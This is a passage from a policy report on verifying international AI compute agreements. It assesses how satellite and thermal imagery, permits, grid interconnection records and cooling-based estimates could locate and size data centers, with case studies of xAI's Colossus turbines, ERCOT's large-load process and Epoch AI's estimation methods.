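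Both positions are reasonable because they concern different tasks. Heim and Pilz are right that a photograph of a roof cannot replace an inventory of the chips below it. But a verifier looking for undeclared sites only needs to know at first that a building is probably a data center, and inspectors can count the chips later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also cautions that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

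The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown, because even enormous ones can look too generic to recognize. Its report describes automated detection as mostly conceptual so far.

### Automating the search

In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built an automated detector called Data Center Classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

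The pattern makes sense because larger sites need different cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat but fits in a building of 2,000 square meters. It needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

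The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between those two sizes, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the agreement. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a much larger site, even if the run lasts two years, so a classifier like Clymer's should recognize the site unless its owner has disguised it or split the run among several buildings. But the largest site that the classifier missed could hold roughly 3,200 H100s, which, on the assumptions used earlier, could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 46 days and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in less than five.

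A national search also depends on how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary building for a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten give no rate for these false alarms, so this calculation is illustrative. Suppose a country has 6 million commercial buildings, roughly as many as the United States, and five hidden data centers above 10 MW. Suppose also that the classifier finds all five and that verifiers have removed every declared data center from the results.

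| Share of ordinary buildings wrongly flagged | False alarms | Hidden data centers among the flagged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60,000 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600 | 1 in 121 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 1 in 13 |

A classifier that is right about 99.9% of ordinary buildings would still leave 6,000 false alarms. Buying a sharp image of each at $500 would cost about $3 million, which is affordable, but sending inspectors to all 6,000 would be impractical. If human analysts could use the sharper images to dismiss 99% of the false alarms without missing a real site, inspectors would have 65 places to visit, five of them hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues favor this sort of approach, using images and other open information to list suspect sites for inspectors to check.

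Some false alarms would remain however closely analysts studied the images. Cryptocurrency mines also need substations and heavy cooling, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. An agreement could resolve most of these false alarms with little effort by requiring large mines to register too.

The search can also miss sites well above 10 MW. Epoch AI says that its methods may miss data centers too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 50 MW site might be easy to recognize in an image but still go unnoticed because nobody had a reason to look there. Under the earlier assumptions, it could hold about 31,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly 15 months.

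### Looking for heat

Thermal cameras can help show whether a finished building is running, because they record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Ordinary images are poor evidence of this because they may show little change once construction ends, apart from the cars in the parking lot.

The British company SatVu produces the sharpest commercial thermal images from orbit. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that each pixel covers 3.5 meters on a side, about ten times finer than other thermal instruments in orbit. A 2,000-square-meter building covers about 160 pixels at that resolution. If the pixels were ten times as wide, it would cover fewer than two, and its heat would blur into the surroundings.

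SatVu's demonstration image shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, probably Riot Platforms' 700 MW site. Some of the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards are warm and others are not, which indicates which parts of the site were active. However, heat alone does not reveal whether chips are running AI workloads or, as in Rockdale, mining bitcoin.

SatVu (2025) presented the image as a view of "near-real-time activity", but the satellite that took it had failed in December 2023, two years before the release. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promises continuous monitoring "regardless of weather". This is doubtful for an infrared camera, because clouds block heat radiation as well as visible light.

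A drone survey gives a clearer example of how thermal images can show whether a data center is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center with a reported start date of October 2025. Its cooling units were on the roof, so it could have looked operational in an ordinary photograph. The thermal images showed the units were uniformly cold, and SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded the building was not yet running. A verifier could use the same method to check a declaration that a site is shut down, though a single image would show only that the equipment was off when the image was taken.

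In a search for unknown data centers, heat is more useful for checking candidate buildings than for finding them. A 10 MW data center in a 2,000-square-meter building gives off about 5 kilowatts per square meter, roughly five times as much as the midday sun delivers. Much of that heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, but it should still help to distinguish a busy data center from a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because a data center's chips run day and night. Factories that run around the clock may look similar, so a thermal search would also produce false alarms.

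### Hidden cooling, clouds and restricted images

Someone hiding a data center can try to conceal the features that searchers look for. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of the chips is hard to mask. They also describe two ways to evade it, building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues add that a data center could itself be underwater. Intelligence agencies have ways to detect underground construction, and digging out a site and removing its heat unnoticed would be much harder at 100 MW than at 1 MW.

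Cooling equipment can be hard to see even when a company isn't trying to hide it. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it argues that the massive chillers at the largest sites are hard to hide. This is persuasive for commercial data centers, whose owners want cheap cooling and have little reason to disguise it. A government with a secret program might pay much more to conceal its cooling.

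Clouds and smoke can also block the view. In most places a searcher can wait for a clear day, but in very cloudy regions months of construction may pass between usable images. Smaller data centers in existing buildings are even harder to find, because there may be no construction to see.

Access to images can also depend on the governments that the searchers are trying to check. Governments license commercial satellite companies and can limit what they photograph or sell. Independent researchers could then have only old images or the free 10-meter ones, which can show a new building but not the fans on its roof. The United States and China would be much less affected because they have their own reconnaissance satellites. Smaller parties to an agreement would have to rely on images from one of the two, or pay for satellites that neither controls.

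## Using permits and other local records

Permit applications describe what a developer plans to build, sometimes before anyone has cleared the land, while satellite images show work already done. Epoch AI counts permits among the most reliable sources on a site's future. American developers file the applications with cities, counties and states, and many local governments post them online in searchable public databases.

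### What each record reveals

The order varies from place to place, but a large project usually leaves most of these records.

| Record | When it usually appears | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning decision | Before construction, often after a public hearing | Location, area and intended use of the land |
| Tax abatement or community benefits agreement | Around the time of approval | The developer, the size of the investment, and promises about water, energy and noise |
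| Water permit or contract | Before the site needs large amounts of water | Daily water use, and so a hint about cooling |
| Air permit | Before the developer installs generators, if it follows the rules | Number and size of generators, and often the address, owner, blueprints and number of buildings |
| Building permit | Before work on each building | Floor area, layout and timing |

Community benefits agreements, in which a developer makes binding promises to a town, can be hard to find. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes a 2026 search by the Federation of American Scientists. At first the searchers knew of only one signed agreement that a city had posted online, in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. They found seven more over the summer, some only through public-records requests. The Lancaster agreement covers water, energy and noise, but leaves many details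 to plans that the developers will submit later.

### Reading an air permit

The air permit is usually the most useful of these records. Data centers need one because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each.

Suppose a permit lists 50 generators of 3 MW each, for a total of 150 MW. Developers often install enough backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so 150 MW is a rough ceiling on the site's power. On the assumptions used earlier, that could run about 94,000 H100s, which would finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months.

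This estimate can be too high, because developers may install spare generators or request more than they build. Projects can also be delayed. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

An estimate that is too low would be worse for a verifier. Epoch AI has found that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers, so the "ceiling" is least reliable at the sites that matter most to an agreement. One plausible reason for the lower backup capacity is that a training run can stop during a power cut and resume from a saved copy, while a service with customers has to keep running. If the 50 generators covered only half the site, its true power would be 300 MW and the same run would take about 11 weeks.

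Cooling figures in permits can be used to check estimates made from satellite images. A permit document for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gives the capacity of its cooling towers as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or about 4.4 kilowatts of heat. The towers can therefore remove about 212 MW of heat, which is within 1% of Epoch AI's estimate from satellite images of their fans.

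### xAI's turbines in Memphis

An air permit is no help if a company installs its generators before applying for one, as xAI did at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

The local chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024, to the surprise of many residents. xAI wanted more electricity than the local grid could supply at first, so it brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center found heat from the turbines in thermal satellite images from that June, according to Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024), citing the county health department, reported in August that the turbines had no air permit. Later that month a Memphis coalition (2024) wrote to the department to object.

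xAI applied for a permit only in January 2025, and *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* (Sainz, 2025) reports that the turbines started up before the company had applied. The Federation of American Scientists' statement that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 therefore appears to be a mistake.

xAI's permit application covered 15 turbines. In spring 2025 SELC hired a plane to photograph the site and counted 35, which could generate up to 421 MW, according to *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025). The mayor and the chamber of commerce maintained that only 15 were operating, but Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that thermal images SELC released in April showed more than 30 in operation. An ordinary photograph could not have shown how many were running.

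xAI said its temporary generators complied with all applicable laws. Officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days without a permit, and the county treated them as "nonroad engines", a legal category for movable equipment. SELC replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway.

The county granted a permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that images showed 24 turbines on the site at about that time. Later in July, xAI told WREG, a Memphis television station, that it had shut down all the temporary turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines, which is consistent with that statement.

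SELC appealed the permit on behalf of a local environmental group and the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal six to one on December 15, the Tri-State Defender reported. According to the Memphis Flyer, the health department's lawyers had stressed that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them temporary turbines needed no permit. In January 2026 the EPA said that it had regulated portable turbines as stationary sources, which do need permits. The NAACP called this a clear rebuke to local leaders.

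A verifier who relied on the permit file would have learned about the turbines seven months after they started running, and would then have counted 15 instead of 35. Even the count of 35 is a poor measure of computing, because those turbines and the grid connection could together supply about 570 MW, while the site's published expected capacity was 300 MW. Some turbines were probably spares or stopgaps.

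### The same dispute in Mississippi

xAI, which is now part of Musk's company SpaceX, repeated the approach on a larger scale for its next data center, Colossus 2. The building is in Memphis, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Somebody searching only Tennessee's air permits would have missed the plant.

Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* how the turbines went up without a permit. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would be exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that there were at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

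The true number of turbines was much higher by summer. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its figure of 59 from regulators' emails. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) puts the regulators' count at 69 by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. The two counts may come from different dates. State officials had a better count than the public did, and black fabric on the fence hid most of the plant from the road.

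The US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit in June, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security, but the court refused in October. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the plant was not a mobile source, although the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view that it was. The lawsuit can proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties.

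xAI has been replacing its temporary power arrangements. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* reports that Mississippi upheld permits for a permanent plant in Southaven. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reports that Colossus 2 now also draws power from the regional grid.

The possible fines give companies little reason to wait for a permit. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Even if a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fines would total about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview that AI data centers can earn at least $10 million a year per megawatt, which is more than $13 million a day for 495 MW.

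The Justice Department's intervention matters more for an international agreement because it shows that a home government may defend a company's undocumented power supply when it considers the data center important to national security. A treaty partner could not rely on that government to make the company file its paperwork.

### What the Memphis utility disclosed

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, published more about Colossus than most utilities reveal about a customer. In July 2024 it released a satellite image showing an existing substation labeled 8 MW and the site of a future one labeled 150 MW.

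The Federation of American Scientists used this to interpret an image from October 2025 that showed a third substation. It was roughly the same size as the second, so it could probably supply about 150 MW too. The method gave the right answer, although that answer was already public. MLGW (2025) had said in May that the third substation was under construction and would supply another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW.

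The labels were also inexact. The second substation delivered 142 MW, and the old one supplied the remaining 8 MW of the first 150 MW. In an earlier fact sheet, *xAi Project Quick Facts*, MLGW had expected the old substation to provide 50 MW after an upgrade. The split between the substations changed but the total didn't, so a verifier with figures for only one substation could have been badly wrong about the site.

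At Colossus 2, the utility's figures were accurate but revealed almost nothing about the computers. In July 2025, MLGW (2025) said it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the address, no more than a small commercial customer might use, and was not powering the supercomputer. Two months earlier, it had described talks about supplying between 260 MW and 1.1 GW there. The gap strongly suggested that the power would come from somewhere else.

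### How governments and companies close the records

Public-records laws usually let officials withhold trade secrets and other proprietary information. Companies can cite these exemptions to ask agencies to redact water use, power demand or equipment details, and agencies often agree. An NDA can also require officials to warn the company before they release anything.

Redacting water volumes can hide a data center's approximate size, as it did in Google's Virginia water contracts before a judge ruled for disclosure. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so the 2 million gallons a day in those contracts could remove about 210 MW of heat, and the 8 million allowed after an expansion could remove about 850 MW. These are upper estimates of the heat removed by evaporation, because real cooling systems drain some of their water and a company may not use its full allowance,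 but they still distinguish a large data center from a much larger one.

Outcomes like this depend on state law. If a state exempts a whole class of documents from disclosure, a town cannot release them, even if it is willing to. The Federation of American Scientists found that most states did not have such broad prohibitions, so it was able to obtain several of its eight agreements.

Using a shell company makes a developer's records harder to find, but the records remain public. In Memphis, xAI's real estate affiliate, CTC Property LLC, defended the air permit. In Mississippi, xAI used a subsidiary called MZX Tech. Searching a permit database for "xAI" could miss both companies, so it is safer to search by address once satellite images or a news report have identified it.

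Even when a record is redacted or filed under an unfamiliar company name, a court or the home government can obtain it in full. Mississippi's exemption, however, meant that xAI did not have to file a permit application for the temporary turbines at all. A government that wanted to keep a site out of its public records could do the same by exempting "temporary" equipment or national security projects.

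### Outside the United States

Publication rules vary even more between countries than between American counties. For the Ajman data center, the Federation of American Scientists relied on press releases rather than permits, and the developer chose their content and timing.

Local governments in China publish some information about data centers. A page like Wuhu's announcement about DeepSeek's model can give a verifier a location, a project name or a user to investigate. It is not equivalent to an American air permit unless it also lists equipment, and a foreign verifier cannot go to a local court to demand the missing pages. Officials can also stop publishing once they learn that foreigners are using the information.

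Without permits, a verifier loses most of the advance notice. Epoch AI says it can't see a data center's future as clearly without regulatory documents, especially before construction begins. Once the buildings are up, images can replace only some of the missing information. An analyst can count 50 generators beside a hall in any country, but without a permit or a legible label, the analyst has to guess whether each one supplies 2 MW or 3 MW, and so whether the site has 100 MW or 150 MW of backup power.

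## Tracing electricity through grid requests and supply contracts

A developer who wants grid power for a data center has to tell the local utility how many megawatts the site needs, where, and from what date. The developer has good reason to ask for enough, since a substation that is too small would leave chips idle. A verifier could learn more about a site's size from these records than from most photographs, but in the United States the public sees few of them.

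### From request to power

In Texas, local utilities own the wires, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the grid for most of the state. To connect a large electricity user or a power plant to the grid, a company files an interconnection request with the utility, which passes it to ERCOT. Until the summer of 2026, companies could join the queue by filling in an information form, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. ERCOT often knew only a project's megawatts, timing and rough location, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

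Engineers then study whether the grid can carry the extra demand. The customer supplies a computer model of its electrical equipment, because a large data center that disconnects suddenly can disrupt the supply to other customers. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* describes a pending rule that would make developers check these models against tests on the actual equipment. Site changes that could affect how the data center handles voltage dips would need further review. If the rule passes, ERCOT will hold unusually detailed and current descriptions of the power equipment at these sites.

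ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, but each large new request could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it. It now studies users of 75 MW or more in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero (ERCOT, 2026). *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) explains that most projects had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt by July 24 to enter Batch Zero. That is $15 million for a 300 MW site.

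After the study, the customer commits to the project and the substation is built. The last step is energization, when ERCOT lets the site start drawing power. Utility Dive (2026) reports that in August 2026, 17 large users had passed every stage except energization. They expected to reach a combined peak of 6.6 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) over about five years.

| Step | Main documents | Who holds them | What the public usually sees |
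|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Load information form | Utility and grid operator | Totals for the whole grid |
| Study | Equipment models and grid simulations | Utility and grid operator | Totals by stage, and later a plan for new lines |
| Agreement | Connection agreement, proof of land, supply contract | Customer and utility or power seller, and sometimes a state regulator | Nothing, or a redacted contract |
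| Substation | Engineering drawings, applications for new lines | Utility, and the regulator for major lines | The structure itself and the line application |
| Energization | Request to energize, then meter readings | Utility and grid operator | Totals |

ERCOT also shares news about individual projects only within this group. In September, it sent its provisional decisions on Batch Zero projects to the projects' utilities, as ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) explains. The utilities then had to notify any customer whose project ERCOT had moved to a less favorable category.

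### Public lists of power plants, totals for large users

ERCOT publishes a monthly list of the proposed power plants in its interconnection queue, with each plant's name, county, fuel and capacity. Federal rules require grid operators elsewhere to post similar lists, so outsiders can follow proposed plants closely. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026) counted 14 GW of new plants entering ERCOT's queue in two weeks last summer. Almost all of them would burn gas, and the largest were clustered in central and east Texas.

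For large users, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) gives totals for each stage of the interconnection process. It lists how many gigawatts have approved studies, but not which county they are in or who requested them.

The difference is largely historical. Power plant developers compete for space on shared lines and need to know who is ahead of them, whereas utilities have long treated a factory's electricity use as private. That privacy made sense when a new customer seldom changed anyone else's plans, but it makes less sense when one customer wants as much power as a city.

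The plant list can still help locate a data center. If a developer proposes a large gas plant in a county with little other demand, a searcher has a reason to check satellite images of the surrounding land. Most new plants serve the wider grid, though, so many of these searches won't find a data center.

### Three grounds for confidentiality

Utilities withhold customers' records partly to protect customers' privacy. Some state regulators have used a "15/15" rule, under which a utility may publish a combined figure only if it covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of the total. The rule protects households and small businesses, but it also prevents a utility from publishing a county's total electricity use if one data center accounts for half of it.

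The second ground is commercial. Customers say that rivals could work out their costs and plans from the terms of their contracts. A very large customer often negotiates its own rates, and the utility files the contract with the state regulator under seal, with a redacted copy for the public. In much of Texas, customers buy electricity from competing retailers, so there may be no contract for a regulator to approve.

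The third is security. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, restricts access to "critical energy infrastructure information". This category covers engineering details that could help someone plan an attack on the grid, but not information that merely gives a facility's general location. Security is a sound reason to withhold a simulation of which line failures would black out a city, but a poor reason to withhold a proposed data center's county and size in megawatts, which grid operators already publish for power plants.

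In 2024 the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants to supply Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish. Entergy kept its contract with Meta confidential, including the detailed financial terms, which made it hard for other customers to judge how much of the cost they might pay. But Entergy had to describe the plants to get them approved, so the public learned that their combined capacity would be 2,262 MW. The contract's 15-year term also became public. The commission approved the plants in August 2025.

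The public part was more useful to a verifier. On the assumptions used earlier, 2,262 MW could run about 1.4 million H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days. This is only a rough guide to Hyperion's size, because the plants can serve other customers and the data center can draw on the rest of the grid. Still, the public figure is enough to place the site far above any proposed limit without unsealing the contract.

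### Why requests overstate what companies will build

By August 2026, ERCOT had requests to connect about 474 GW of demand, around 90% of it for data centers. Its record peak demand is 85.5 GW. The increase reported in ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) implies that the queue was about 232 GW at the end of 2025, roughly half its August size.

Companies will not build most of this. A developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver power first may request it for the same project in several places. Others apply before they have a tenant or the money, hoping to sell a site with a place in the queue. Utility Dive cites experts who think a substantial part of the queue is speculative or duplicate. In ERCOT's breakdown for April, reported by Data Center Frontier, little of it had got far.

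| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The total was about 76 times the operating figure. ERCOT calculates the operating figure by adding up the highest demand each site has ever recorded, which overstates their combined peak because the sites did not all peak at the same moment. The operating figure also includes cryptocurrency mines and factories.

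Utilities have begun to filter the requests. AEP Texas asks customers to disclose overlapping applications, prove that they control the land and pay for construction up front. It reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030. Contracts are firmer than requests, but this total is still several times what all of ERCOT's large users draw today. ERCOT's records cover only Texas, so they cannot show whether an applicant has also requested power for the same project in Ohio.

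Duplicate requests waste a verifier's time, but they don't hide anything. A verifier who can see individual requests could discard most of the duplicates by checking whether anyone has cleared the land at the proposed site. Missing and misleading requests are more dangerous. About a tenth of the requested power is for something other than data centers, and a cheat could describe a secret site as a factory.

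The 75 MW threshold leaves another gap, because a 74 MW site could power about 46,000 H100s and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months without entering the batch process. ERCOT does know of some smaller projects. According to Utility Dive, an April count found that utilities expected to eventually connect 157 medium-sized data centers and cryptocurrency sites with a combined demand of almost 8.8 GW.

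### Texas and federal rules in late 2026

Texas now requires much more information from large electricity users than it did a year ago. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, required regulators to write new connection standards for users of 75 MW or more, with financial and disclosure requirements, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). The state's Public Utility Commission approved the batch process for data center power requests on June 18, 2026.

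On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections until ERCOT and the commission had audited the projects. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. The commission later let ERCOT continue processing requests during the audit. ERCOT's final report was due on December 10. The audit has delayed the Batch Zero study past its original April 2027 deadline.

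The audit collects much of the information that NDAs and shell companies hide from residents. It covers ownership, expected power demand, on-site generation and cooling technology, and extends to data centers of 25 MW and above. Under the related checks for Batch Zero, an authorized representative must swear to the customer's answers, and a company that relies on affiliates to qualify must file a form for each one, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*. A shell company that hides a buyer from a county may therefore be much less effective at hiding that buyer from the grid operator.

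Weber (2026), in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, reports that ERCOT published its questions in September. ERCOT has since asked developers for permission to publish their answers. By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let it disclose their electricity demand, water use and noise levels, according to Foxhall (2026), in *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*. Others may agree, but the low number suggests that voluntary disclosure will leave most of the answers unpublished.

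Federal rules are less settled. In October 2025 the Energy Department told FERC to write rules for connecting large users. FERC took public comments but decided that a general rule would be too slow, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On June 18, 2026, it instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which do not include ERCOT, to justify or reform their own rules. The orders did not change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

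The operators filed their proposals on November 16. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, whose grid covers Virginia's data centers and much of Ohio, proposed studying large users and power plants in a single one-year review. A joint review would be a good opportunity to publish connection requests from both groups in the same detail, but its purpose is to connect projects faster.

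FERC also has limited power over the states. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, partly because cutting power to large users that lacked matching new generation would have intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A treaty that relied on American grid records would probably need state regulators' cooperation too, or a new federal law.

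### Power that bypasses the grid

Developers can avoid much of this process by generating electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power. ERCOT says a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside its process, although the site might still have to register with the state commission. Soos advised developers in August to consider such options if they wanted power quickly. Closer scrutiny of grid requests may therefore keep some data centers out of the records Texas is trying to improve.

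Many sites will combine grid power with their own generation. A new ERCOT option lets customers subtract their own generation from the transmission capacity they need. A 500 MW data center with 400 MW of its own turbines might then need only 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT would have a form describing both the site and its generators, but anyone who saw only the grid figure would underestimate the site's power demand by a factor of five. A company that shares an existing power plant's connection can also leave a record, because Texas requires notice to ERCOT and the commission's approval for many of these arrangements.

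If a site has made no grid request, a verifier has to look at its fuel supply and generating equipment. A 300 MW site needs roughly 70 million cubic feet of gas a day if it uses simple turbines, which turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, or 40 million with the most efficient plants. A verifier who knows the capacity of the site's gas pipeline can therefore estimate the site's maximum power to within a factor of about two. Companies need a FERC certificate to build a pipeline between states, and the application describes the pipeline's route and capacity. A pipeline that stays within Texas needs only state permits, which reveal less.

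Turbine orders can give earlier warning, since buyers may wait years for the largest models. Manufacturers know the customer and the delivery date, but their public announcements often omit the customer's name. Smaller turbines and engines are easier to get from other suppliers or to rent, as xAI's trailer-mounted units in Mississippi showed. Where a state requires emissions reports, they can be used with the air permit to help show how much a site ran its generators.

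Epoch AI expects almost every data center that starts on its own power to connect to the grid eventually, so commercial sites may be missing from grid records for only a few years. A government with a secret project could accept the extra cost of staying off the grid and never connect.

### What a foreign state can obtain

Without cooperation, a foreign government can read the same American records as any resident, including lists of proposed power plants, redacted contracts, and applications for pipelines and transmission lines. It can then use its own satellites to look for substations and turbines nearby. It cannot demand an individual data center's grid request, equipment model or supply contract. ERCOT has the request and equipment model for Texas sites of 75 MW or more on the grid, and could hand them over if American law allowed it. The supply contract would usually have to come from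 the customer or the company that sells it power.

American analysts have fewer public records to work from when they study China. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run almost all of the country's grid, and a foreign government has no public file on each large customer. It can still photograph new power lines and substations to estimate a rough upper limit on a site's demand.

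Equipment orders might help in countries that import their turbines. American, German and Japanese companies make most of the world's largest gas turbines, and their governments could ask them where they delivered the machines. Their answers would reveal little about a Chinese data center that used domestic equipment or took its power from the existing grid.

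## Estimating how much compute a site holds

When a site's power contract is secret, analysts can estimate its electricity use from its cooling equipment, because more computing produces more heat, which takes larger equipment to remove. Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate the site's power use in megawatts, then its number of chips, and finally its computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Secrecy hinders the steps after the first most, because analysts can usually see the cooling equipment outdoors but can't see the chips inside.

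### From fans to megawatts

The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, counts the units and their fans, and measures them. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area are good guides to how much heat a unit can remove. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

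total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI uses PUE at full capacity and assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient data centers, and 1.4 for most others.

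At Google's site in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. The water flow in Google's permit implies 212 MW (144,480 gallons a minute ÷ 3 × 4.4 kilowatts), which is within 1% of the model's figure.

This test is weaker than it looks because converting water flow to heat requires assuming how much the water cools. Three gallons a minute carry away 4.4 kilowatts only if the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. If it cools by 5 degrees, the same flow removes half as much heat. The match therefore shows that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating from a photograph, but not that it can predict how much heat Google's tower removes in use.

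Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building only 79 MW of IT power, well under half the towers' rated capacity of 210.5 MW. Google may have installed spare towers or may run them below capacity. Dividing the rated capacity by a small overhead would have given more than twice Epoch AI's figure for IT power.

### How accurate the power estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in its checks. In the two cases where it found the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that figure.

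Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW. The real errors may be larger at secretive sites, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, which exists only where somebody has disclosed something.

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle fills with chips for OpenAI, is about as well documented as a large data center gets. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building, some direct reports and others based on the cooling or the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Oracle executive told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. That is 103 MW of IT power per building,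 or about 144 MW of total power per building at a peak PUE of 1.4. The developer, Crusoe, had already reported the same 103 MW, so Oracle's statement confirms Crusoe's figure more than it tests estimates made from images.

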